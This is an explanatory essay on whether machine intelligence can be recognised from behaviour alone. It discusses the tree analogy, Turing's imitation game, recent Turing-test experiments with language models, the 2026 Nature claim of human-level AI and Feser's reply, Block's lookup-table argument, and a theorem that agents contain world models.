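# Whether machine intelligence can be recognised from behaviour alone, and the comparison with a tree

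## The question and the terms it uses

Whether people can recognise machine intelligence from behaviour alone is a question in the philosophy of mind and of artificial intelligence. It concerns how much an observer can learn about a machine's intelligence from what the machine does and produces, without looking inside. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the question its best-known form in 1950. In his test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The question is now also a practical one. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* discusses a group of experts who will have to decide when AI has reached human-level intelligence.

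To pass Turing's test, a machine had to pass for a person. A mind that resembles no person is a harder case, and arguments about it often use a comparison with a tree. A sceptic says that nobody could tell how intelligent a tree is. People call a thing intelligent when it does what they expect an intelligent thing to do, an idea Turing came close to in 1948. They expect it to talk, use tools or solve puzzles at a speed they can follow. A tree does none of these things, so people judge it unintelligent, and they would do so even if it were intelligent. The sceptic holds that a machine with an alien mind would be in the same position.

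The reply is that an intelligence would show in its effects. If a forest diverted a river towards its own roots, or a machine produced a cure that every laboratory had failed to find, an observer would have good reason to suspect intelligence, however strange the thing responsible. The sceptic can answer that someone still has to recognise the diverted river or the cure as an achievement, and that people will recognise only the achievements they understand.

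The tree comparison is a form of argument that several writers use, and those who accept its first step disagree about where it leads. In *Plant intelligence dux*, the botanist Anthony Trewavas blames "animal-tinted glasses" for the failure to notice intelligence in plants, because animals move about to find food on a timescale that makes clever behaviour easy to spot, while plants seem motionless. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam go much further and argue that intelligence exists only relative to human expectations. The philosopher Michael Marder, in an essay for The Philosophical Salon, also objects to the human yardstick, but he would replace it with a single "general biological" intelligence quotient for an oak, a mouse and a human, which would score how well each adapts, collaborates and solves problems in its own surroundings. He admits that an oak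 can't answer a questionnaire and that human interpreters would have to work hard.

Marder's proposal exposes a gap in the sceptic's argument. Even if people habitually judge intelligence by its likeness to their own, the sceptic needs a separate argument to show that they could not judge it in any other way.

### Two questions

The exchange about the tree confuses the question of what makes a system intelligent with the question of how an observer can tell that it is. An answer to the first would be true whether or not anyone observed the system, while an answer to the second has to mention evidence that an observer could get.

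A person can give different answers to the questions of what makes a thing intelligent and how we can tell that it is. Suppose a teacher talks with a machine every day for a year, on subjects nobody could have scripted, and it keeps up with her throughout. She says that an intelligent thing must reason, and that sensible replies are not enough, because an imagined lookup-table machine could give them by retrieving stored answers without reasoning. She judges this particular machine intelligent because of the year of conversation, since she does not believe anyone could build a table large enough to have kept it up. Her first answer is about what goes on inside the machine and her second is entirely about its behaviour, so they do not contradict each other.

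Many people seem drawn to both answers. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2008) tried to reconcile them. Philosophers have mostly concluded that passing Turing's test does not guarantee intelligence, but Shieber thought that if a machine passed a full version of the test, only "orneriness" would lead anyone to deny that it was intelligent.

The readings of Turing's test that Graham Oppy and David Dowe describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* divide in the same way. Some philosophers take passing to be a logical guarantee of intelligence. That ties the test to what intelligence *is*, so a single conceivable exception, such as the lookup-table machine, is enough to refute it. Others take passing as evidence, which further facts can strengthen or overturn. Longer sessions and more skilful judges would strengthen that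 evidence. Discovering that a hidden person had been working the machine by remote control, an example Oppy and Dowe take from the philosopher James Moor, would overturn it. If passing is treated as evidence, the test can survive imaginary exceptions, provided that they are rare or impossible in practice.

A tree fails every test of conversation, but this counts decisively against its intelligence only if passing is a *necessary* condition for intelligence, and hardly anyone has defended that view. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing treated success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and he recognised that an intelligent machine might do badly. Oppy and Dowe note that intelligent creatures might fail because, for example, they do not share the human way of life, refuse to join in a game of pretence, or speak a language with very different conventions.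 The sceptic is therefore right that a tree's silence proves very little, but it does not follow that all other evidence would be equally useless.

### Three kinds of evidence

An observer who wants to know whether a system is intelligent can draw on three kinds of evidence.

**Behaviour in a test.** Behaviour is what a system does in response to its inputs, as seen from outside. In a test the observer chooses the inputs, so she can repeat a question, vary it and rule out luck. But the test has to suit the thing tested. Christian Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, describes octopuses that learned laboratory mazes rather slowly, while others in captivity took only a few minutes to work out that they could put out an aquarium's bright lights by squirting water at them. He suggests that the experiments may not have involved anything the octopuses wanted. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence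 In A More-Than-Human World* describes a bias in the choice of tasks. Researchers have compared animals with human infants and children on tasks that play to human strengths.

**Effects** are the changes a system leaves in the world, including artefacts and results found after it has acted. Archaeologists work this way when they infer the abilities of early humans from stone hand-axes. The observer does not need to be present, or to share a language or a pace of life with the maker. But she cannot control the conditions in which the effects were produced. From a single impressive object, she cannot tell how many failures came before it, or whether it came from a planner or a blind process such as natural selection.

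**Inspecting the inside** means examining the mechanism, such as program code, a brain or the chemistry of a cell. It could reveal that a fluent conversation comes from a lookup table. It can also show activity in something that looks idle. Trewavas's group found that a touch or a brief gust of wind sets off a calcium signal inside a plant within about a tenth of a second, long before anyone could see the plant respond.

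Whether evidence counts as behaviour or as an effect depends on how the observer gets it. A chess game watched live is behaviour, and a record of the same game found later is an effect. Judging a machine by "behaviour alone" allows both kinds of evidence, because both are available from outside the machine, but excludes inspecting its internals. A stricter reading would allow only behaviour in a test, which would settle the dispute about the tree unfairly, since the reply to the sceptic relies on effects.

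### What "intelligence" means

Whether a tree counts as intelligent depends heavily on how intelligence is defined. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and found that many of them differ mainly in wording.

The first definition is that intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment. Hoffmann quotes the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that almost all definitions agree on at least this. A tree meets it easily, because it cannot move away from drought or shade and has to adjust its growth to them. Trewavas (2026), in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, defines intelligence as behaviour that varies adaptively during an individual's lifetime, and his example is a small flowering plant that grows far more root in dry soil and much larger leaves in shade.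 By that standard a tree is intelligent, and so is nearly everything alive, as Trewavas readily accepts. The definition is therefore of little use for judging *how* intelligent a tree is, or whether its intelligence differs from that of grass.

The second idea is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter adopted this definition, and most of the AI researchers in their collection offer something close to it. It doesn't mention life or survival, so it is easier to apply to machines. Whether a tree is intelligent becomes uncertain, because the answer depends on whether a tree has goals, as opposed to processes that happen to keep it alive, and on how wide a range of environments counts as "many". The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that people would do badly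 on a strict reading too, since almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. They accept a definition of this type but deny that it yields a single scale, because there is no non-arbitrary way to weigh so many goals and environments against each other.

The third idea is that an intelligent machine does what humans do. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues, set out plans for the 1956 summer project that gave artificial intelligence its name. They hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, improve themselves, and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans", but they did not offer a definition. A tree fails this standard, and so would an alien mind that had no use for language and no interest in human problems, however well it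 managed its own affairs.

Some definitions mix these ideas. Howard Gardner's, in Legg and Hutter's collection, refers to solving problems or creating products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings", so the definition itself includes a human audience. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in an immense space of possibilities. Their definition involves a human standard only because they required the space to appear immense "to observers".

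Even if intelligence is defined without reference to humans, the second question, whether people would recognise it, remains open. In *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, Marina Frasca-Spada notes that AI researchers tend to identify intelligence with intelligent action, meaning action that achieves a system's ends in difficult conditions. By that definition, she observes, people are surrounded by plant and animal intelligence and routinely fail to recognise it. She sees no particular reason to expect them to do better with extraterrestrials. Her example separates the sceptic's two claims, because a tree could be intelligent by a clear standard without people recognising it.

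### Superintelligence and consciousness

The tree raises the problem of a mind unlike the human one, and superintelligence adds the problem of a mind greater than it. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. That work includes designing machines, so Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to design better ones, which would design better ones still. The usual name is now "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book of that title as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

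Both definitions use the human level as their benchmark, but neither requires the machine to work or behave like a person. Both are also broad, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

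In the same paper Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, meaning that it would have experiences of its own. Intelligence and consciousness are best treated separately, because people can agree that a machine is able to find a proof or win a game while disputing whether it can feel anything, and evidence for the ability need not be evidence for the feeling. Definitions that combine the two also make disagreements hard to follow. James Drever, a psychologist in Legg and Hutter's collection, required an intelligent creature to be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour bears on an objective. Under his definition, an argument about whether a tree is intelligent becomes an argument about whether it is aware of anything. The philosopher Claudia Rosciglione (2026) avoids this difficulty in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* by separating the two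 questions. She denies that plants have intelligence in the strong sense that involves conscious or deliberate problem-solving, but allows that they may have a minimal form of cognition without consciousness. Whether a system's interests count, which is the question of its moral status, is a separate issue, and the dispute over recognition does not depend on it.

### Four views

Four views differ on how much outside evidence can show about whether a system is intelligent. The *performance view* is that a system is intelligent if it performs well enough over a wide enough range of tasks, whatever produces the performance. The *process view* is that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so two systems that behave identically could differ in intelligence. The *expectation view*, which Desmond and Haslam hold, is that people call something intelligent when it meets or surprises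 their human-centred expectations, and that there is no further fact about whether it is intelligent. The *effects view* is that intelligence, whatever form it takes, shows in outcomes that chance would be very unlikely to produce. Some defenders of this view measure that improbability as "optimisation power".

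## Whether good performance is enough, or the process behind it matters

Everyday practice supports the view that good performance is enough. People decide that a colleague understands statistics by talking to her and watching her handle a problem that is new to her, without examining her brain. Someone who demands more than this of a machine has to say what the extra requirement is and why people need not meet it.

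The philosopher Ned Block gave two further arguments for the view that good performance is enough in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), although he rejected that view. In one, humans meet Martians who behave just as people do. The two species trade, read each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Later their psychologists discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from human ones. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent, and most people would probably agree.

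The other argument is that intelligence seems much harder to fake than pain. An actor can show every sign of pain without being in pain, but a player who wants to look good at chess has to find good moves. Block admitted that, for this reason, the usual objections to behaviourism (the doctrine that mental states are just dispositions to behave) do not refute the claim that intelligent behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, so he had to invent a new kind of example.

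### The imitation game

Turing's test began as a variation on a party game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

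Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Later in the paper, Turing explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. A machine can therefore do better in the game by hiding some of what it can do.

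Turing's defence of the game was mainly a reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same goes for other people. Instead of arguing about this for ever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already use something like the game in oral examinations to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks a candidate who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the candidate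 replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. It is hard to satisfy an examiner with prepared answers when each question depends on the last reply, which is the best reason for treating conversation as evidence of intelligence.

In *Intelligence is not deception*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar (2025) accepts that behaviour can be evidence of intelligence but objects to Turing's imitation game because it rewards impersonation. He thinks Turing was mainly concerned with false negatives, meaning intelligent machines that people fail to recognise. A good test also has to avoid false positives, and Pantsar sees no reason why skill at impersonation should be the mark of intelligence. He proposes placing an AI system in an existing human community, whose members do not know that they are testing anything, and seeing whether they identify it as a computer after many interactions. This removes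 the contest in deception and lengthens the test, but a system still fails if it seems like a machine. An intelligent system that was openly unlike a human would therefore do as badly in Pantsar's test as in Turing's.

### The game played with language models

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported running the three-party game with large language models, which generate text after training on a great deal of human writing. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and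 an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

Some of the models received a persona, which told them to write like an introverted 19-year-old interested in internet culture, use slang and usually reply in fewer than five words. Without the persona, a model received little more than some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. For comparison, the experiment included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that picks out keywords and answers with stock phrases. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human.

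| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that in both groups, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Whether the other models passed depends on the scoring. Diane Proudfoot points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing never said how many rounds to play, and that some readers take his 70 per cent prediction as the pass mark. By that mark, GPT-4.5 passed even without the persona, because interrogators correctly identified the person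 in only 64 per cent of those games.

A later Finnish experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), gave a similar result, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, about what guessing would produce. With so few games, judges with a modest ability to spot the machine could easily have got the same score.

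These results are strong evidence that people cannot reliably tell such models from a person in a short chat, but much weaker evidence that the models are intelligent, for two reasons that appear in the table. First, a change of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score but almost certainly did not double its intelligence. Second, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that does not understand language. Interrogators sometimes judged ELIZA to be the human because it was ruder than they expected an AI to be.

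Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge and reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when their reason was that a witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen concluded that the game fundamentally tests how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence is no longer enough to pass it. They deny that the successful models relied on simple tricks alone, because a model had to seem more human than a particular real person to win each game. That is a fair point about likeness to humans, but a model that answers in five words has few opportunities to show that it can reason. Defenders of the performance view need evidence from harder tasks.

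### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing-test experiment) and David Danks relied on such evidence to argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Their fields range from philosophy and linguistics to computer science.

They started from a common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It needs breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they did not require a system to be perfect or master every subject, since no person meets that standard. They also did not require it to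 work like a human brain or surpass people.

They sorted the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, roughly what Turing's test measures. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and they thought it unfair to require the third of machines, since people do not need it to count as intelligent.

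The argument depends on treating machines and people alike. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the central passage, which says of general intelligence in other people that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without checking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. According to the comment, there is no reason to apply a different rule to an artificial system, and people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than there is for the models.

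This argument is Turing's polite convention with better evidence behind it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying in the discussion at Daily Nous, objected that an observer who hears a person reason well also knows that the speaker has a human brain. That background makes it likely that the speaker produced the words in much the same way as the observer would have. Maudlin compared this with shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make imitation apples. Engineers have trained language models on human writing, so fluent writing from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same writing from a person.

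Maudlin is right that using this background knowledge is not a prejudice, though a machine's performance is still evidence. The worried shopper can cut the apple open, but she can also smell and taste it, and each test it passes makes an imitation less likely. Similarly, a model gives better evidence of intelligence by solving a hard problem written after its training than by repeating a textbook answer. The case for treating machines and people alike is weakest for small talk and becomes stronger as tasks become harder to prepare for.

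Defining intelligence by human tasks raises a different difficulty. The comment points out that people would regard an alien who communicated only by radio as intelligent, and uses the example to show that intelligence does not need a body. The philosopher Daniel Story objected that such an alien could not do some of the things that humans do, so it might be intelligent and still fail to meet a definition based on human tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the question itself and notes that the comment slides from "general intelligence" to the industry's term "artificial general intelligence". Judging performance by a list of human tasks may work well for language models, which learned from human writing, but badly for anything less like humans.

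### Feser's reply

The philosopher Edward Feser rejected the comment's conclusion within days, in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He argued that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if those are tasks that require intelligence. If they are not, the definition is too broad, because it would include a system that merely mimics intelligence. In the same way, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can "prove" that a lump of pyrite is gold. Feser also argued that abilities in mathematics and science result from intelligence rather than constitute it. He would define intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

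Feser is right that the comment does not show that intelligence is only performance. But he goes too far in suggesting that people cannot detect a thing until they have defined its essence. Miners could tell gold from pyrite by its weight and reaction to acid long before anyone knew what a gold atom was made of. A list of abilities might likewise be a good way to detect intelligence, even if it is a poor definition of it.

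Feser's second argument is that no performance, however good, would show that a computer is intelligent. Stage magicians such as Penn and Teller appear to do magic, but we know without studying the evidence that they don't, because sleight of hand is not the kind of method that could produce real magic. Feser thinks the same is true of computers, because their programs respond to the physical form of symbols and not to what the symbols mean. Better programs, in his view, would only make the simulation more convincing. He calls this a "simple and straightforward conceptual point", and therefore denies that he is offering a rival explanation of the models' success.

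The distinction between form and meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rule book so well that his written replies pass for those of a fluent speaker. The man is only running a program, and Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

The comparison with magic is weaker than Feser suggests. People can recognise ordinary trickery because they know how the tricks work, but nobody has a comparable account of which physical processes can produce intelligence. In Johnson's article, Leon Bergen says of the models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers may have trained a model to predict human writing, but knowing that does not tell us what kind of process the training produced.

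A neuron responds to the chemical and electrical properties of signals, not to their meaning. If that is a reason to deny that computers can think, it seems an equally good reason to deny that brains can. Feser can reply that the human intellect is not purely material, as he believes, but his case then depends on a theory of mind that many philosophers and scientists reject, and is no longer the simple point he took it for. He also doesn't name anything a machine could do that would change his mind. He mentions that people can often trip AI programs up, but when a later program avoids the mistake, he counts that as better mimicry. He has shown that the *Nature* comment left the nature of intelligence unsettled, but not that machines lack intelligence.

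### The lookup-table machine

Block's argument against the performance view has the advantage of relying on a machine whose workings anyone can understand, rather than on a theory about souls or meaning. He calls his own position "psychologism", a version of the process view.

Before attacking the performance view, Block made it as strong as he could. He removed the human judge, because judges can be prejudiced against machines and can be fooled by ELIZA, and supposed that someone could define a "sensible" reply without begging any questions. He also treated intelligence as a capacity, because a person who is paralysed or chooses to act stupid keeps an ability without using it. On the improved view, intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

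1. A person can type only a limited amount in an hour, and there are only finitely many characters to choose from. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. Some of these conversations are ones in which the second speaker's every contribution is sensible. A large and clever team with unlimited time could in principle list them all. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
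3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, prints the fourth, and continues in the same way.
4. Whatever the judge types, the machine gives a sensible reply, so the improved view counts it as intelligent.
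5. The machine does nothing except search a list. In Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and the wit in its conversation belongs to the team.
6. A capacity for sensible replies is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Most of the disagreement is about step 5. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves and playing them against the other. Everyone who learns of his method stops admiring his chess, even though his moves are the same. Block took this to show that, in the ordinary sense of "intelligence", a performance that merely echoes someone else's intelligence is not evidence of one's own.

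Block argues only that at least one kind of process, retrieving stored replies, does not count as intelligence. He does not require an intelligent system to work like a human being, and the Martians in his example are intelligent although they think in an unfamiliar way. A person can therefore accept his conclusion without using the human brain as the standard for alien minds.

Not everyone accepts step 5. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say it is not completely obvious that the machine lacks intelligence, since it does process information, however inefficiently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block that reverses his title, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal process. The behaviour might show a difference at the end of the hour, when the list runs out. Block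 anticipated this objection and answered that people also get tired and die, so nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years, and that the team could prepare a longer list for a longer test.

### How large the machine would have to be

The list in step 2 is far too long for anyone to write. Suppose a conversation is 5,000 characters long and uses only the 26 letters of the alphabet and a space. There are 27 choices for each character, so there are 27^5000 possible texts, or roughly 10^7157. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if a single atom could store a whole conversation, the machine would need the atoms of about 10^7077 universes.

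Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, and the machine has to store only the sensible ones. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives 10^1500 conversations, and the number of possible conversations exceeds the number of atoms by the sixth sentence. The machine can save space by storing one reply to each possible remark instead of many. If the judge contributes half of the hundred sentences, the machine still has to allow for 10^750 different sequences of remarks.

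Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be *logically* possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were the capacity for sensible replies, an unintelligent thing with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The lookup-table machine is absurdly large, but there is no contradiction in describing it. Its size depends on physics, and a different physics would not change what "intelligence" means. Block imagined a universe with infinitely divisible matter, in which the whole list could fit inside a space the size of a human head.

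A defender of the performance view could respond by defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that avoiding such an explosion is the task of intelligence. This definition excludes the lookup table because of its size, but it does so by placing a condition on what happens inside the machine. Block pointed out that anyone who accepts this condition has accepted his view that the process matters.

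So the impossibility of building such a lookup table does not successfully defend the performance view as an account of what intelligence is. It is a good answer to a different worry, that an observer talking to a real machine might be talking to a lookup table. Proudfoot notes that Turing was concerned with machines in the actual world, where some theorists have argued that no lookup table could pass his test. An observer who knows some physics can rule out a lookup table without opening the machine, if the conversation is long and varied enough.

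Oppy and Dowe point out that ruling out the table does not rule out other ways of faking intelligence. Block himself suggested a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small stock of prepared replies with tricks like ELIZA's. It would not have to be perfect, because people in long tests also get bored, misread questions and talk at random. Such a machine could well fool a judge in a five-minute chat about the weather, but it is less likely to do so if the judge asks for the proof of a new theorem and then asks why the third step is needed, since neither a stock of replies nor a change of subject would help.

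Language models do not fit either description well. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, has about 4 × 10^11 adjustable numbers. This is far less than 10^750, so the model cannot contain a separate reply for each conversation and has to work out replies to remarks that nobody foresaw. Maudlin thought language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's machine was clearly unintelligent because a member of the team had already thought of every joke it made. Nobody can say that of a model's answer to a new question, though its training may have supplied many of the pieces. The lookup table shows that some processes do not count as intelligent, but it does not settle whether a language model's process is one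 of them.

### What choices reveal about the process

If an outside observer can rule out one kind of process by size alone, other facts about behaviour might reveal more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices without examining its mechanism. This "world model" is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

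The assumptions about the environment are fairly strict. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in. The agent has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities that govern what happens do not change over time.

Each goal is either a sequence of smaller goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal, written n, is the number of smaller goals in its longest sequence.

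The only assumption about the agent is that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.1, its chance must be at least 90 per cent of the best possible. The agent can have been built or trained in any way, and its preferences need not be rational.

The observer recovers the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose she wants to know how often a button opens a door, and a robot can press it. She tells the robot to press it 100 times, but first to move left if it is aiming for at most 10 openings or right if it is aiming for more than 10. She then repeats this with 20, 30 and so on. A competent robot chooses whichever outcome is more likely, so if it switches from right to left at about 70, she can infer that the button works about 70 per cent of the time. More presses would allow a finer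 estimate, which is why the depth of the goals matters.

The theorem puts a limit on the error. If P is the true probability of a transition, the observer's estimate differs from it by no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event that happens half the time, and an agent that does 90 per cent as well as a perfect one, the error in the agent's model is at most about 0.075 if the agent can manage goals of depth 101, and at most about 0.024 at depth 1,001. A more capable agent must therefore contain a more accurate model. The guarantee is less useful for rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small probability, and an imperfect agent may have learned nothing about them.

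Richens and colleagues tried the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A second theorem shows that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its first action, it can be perfect at such goals without anyone being able to infer the probabilities from its choices. Competence at long tasks is therefore much better evidence of a world model than competence at tasks that depend only on the immediate outcome.

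The result assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, which is unrealistic for most machines and for people. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment. The observer must also set the goals and know that the agent is pursuing them. That requirement is harder to remove for an alien mind, and nobody knows how to give a tree a goal such as opening a door at most 10 times.

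For machines that do accept goals, the theorem weakens the process view's common argument, often made by critics, that language models produce the right words without any model of the world. The *Nature* comment argues, in a passage that a reader quotes at Daily Nous, that any system able to work out the results of a change in conditions has a world model. The theorem supports a similar claim for agents that meet its conditions, since it shows that beyond a certain level of competence they must have a model of their world.

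The theorem does not refute Block, because a lookup table could meet the same conditions. Such a table would list a good action for every goal and every history of events. The observer could query it about the door and recover the probability that the button works, since whoever compiled the table had to take that probability into account. By the theorem's standard the table contains a world model, even though it only retrieves stored answers. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the model is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

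An observer can infer a little more about the process from the number of goals a machine can achieve. Their small environment has only 20 states and 100 combinations of a state and an action, but there are 100^50, or 10^100, goals that name fifty of these combinations in order. A table with one entry for each goal would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a machine of ordinary size did well at all of those goals, an observer could conclude from the outside that it held accurate information about its world and worked out its actions from something much more compact than a list of answers. She would still not know whether it planned each action by looking ahead or followed general rules that it had learned in training from the planning of others. Someone who thinks that only the first of these is intelligent would have to look inside the machine.

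## The view that we judge intelligence by human expectations

The performance and process views both treat intelligence as a fact about the machine. The expectation view also considers the observer, and people defend it with three claims that are easy to confuse. The mildest is that people notice intelligence only where it resembles their own, so they would miss an alien mind. A stronger claim is that the concept of intelligence depends partly on how observers react, as the concepts of colour and beauty seem to. The strongest, made by the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, is that a storm computes as sophisticatedly as a brain, and that the only reason people call the brain intelligent and not the storm is that the brain's activity is like their own.

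### Noticing only what resembles us

The claim about evidence rests on a short argument:

1. People learned what intelligence looks like from other people, and from a few animals that behave somewhat like people.
2. They can notice intelligence in an unfamiliar thing only if what it does or makes resembles those examples.
3. A sufficiently alien mind would do and make nothing that resembled them.
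4. People would therefore be unable to notice a sufficiently alien mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is much stronger than the evidence, which supports only the claim that people *usually* notice intelligence by its likeness to their own. Wolfram pointed out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that it can be difficult to recognise intelligence even in humans with a different education or culture, and that it is harder in other animals. People today can pick out the animals in Stone Age cave paintings because, Wolfram thought, the human visual system still selects the same features. But it is almost impossible to tell whether someone meant a splash of paint as art without knowing the cultural background.

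The same habit affects the search for artefacts. In a note to the book, *Recognizing artifacts*, Wolfram says that people looking for wrecked ships and aircraft in sonar data usually search for straight edges. This can mislead them because nature also makes regular shapes. Some people, for example, have mistaken smooth, lens-shaped clouds for UFOs. Archaeologists often find it very hard to tell whether a piece of rock is a tool, and they have decided largely by comparing it with known tools.

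None of this shows that people can recognise intelligence only by its likeness to their own. Archaeologists have also begun to study how toolmakers worked, and can now identify the effects of the hundreds of orderly blows needed to make a typical flint arrowhead. They sometimes find microscopic wear from use. This evidence depends on how flint breaks and wears, and much less on whether the finished object looks familiar. The sceptic can fairly answer that archaeologists developed these methods on tools humans had made for human purposes, so the methods might fail on anything stranger. That is a reason to doubt these methods, but it does not prove that every method must fail.

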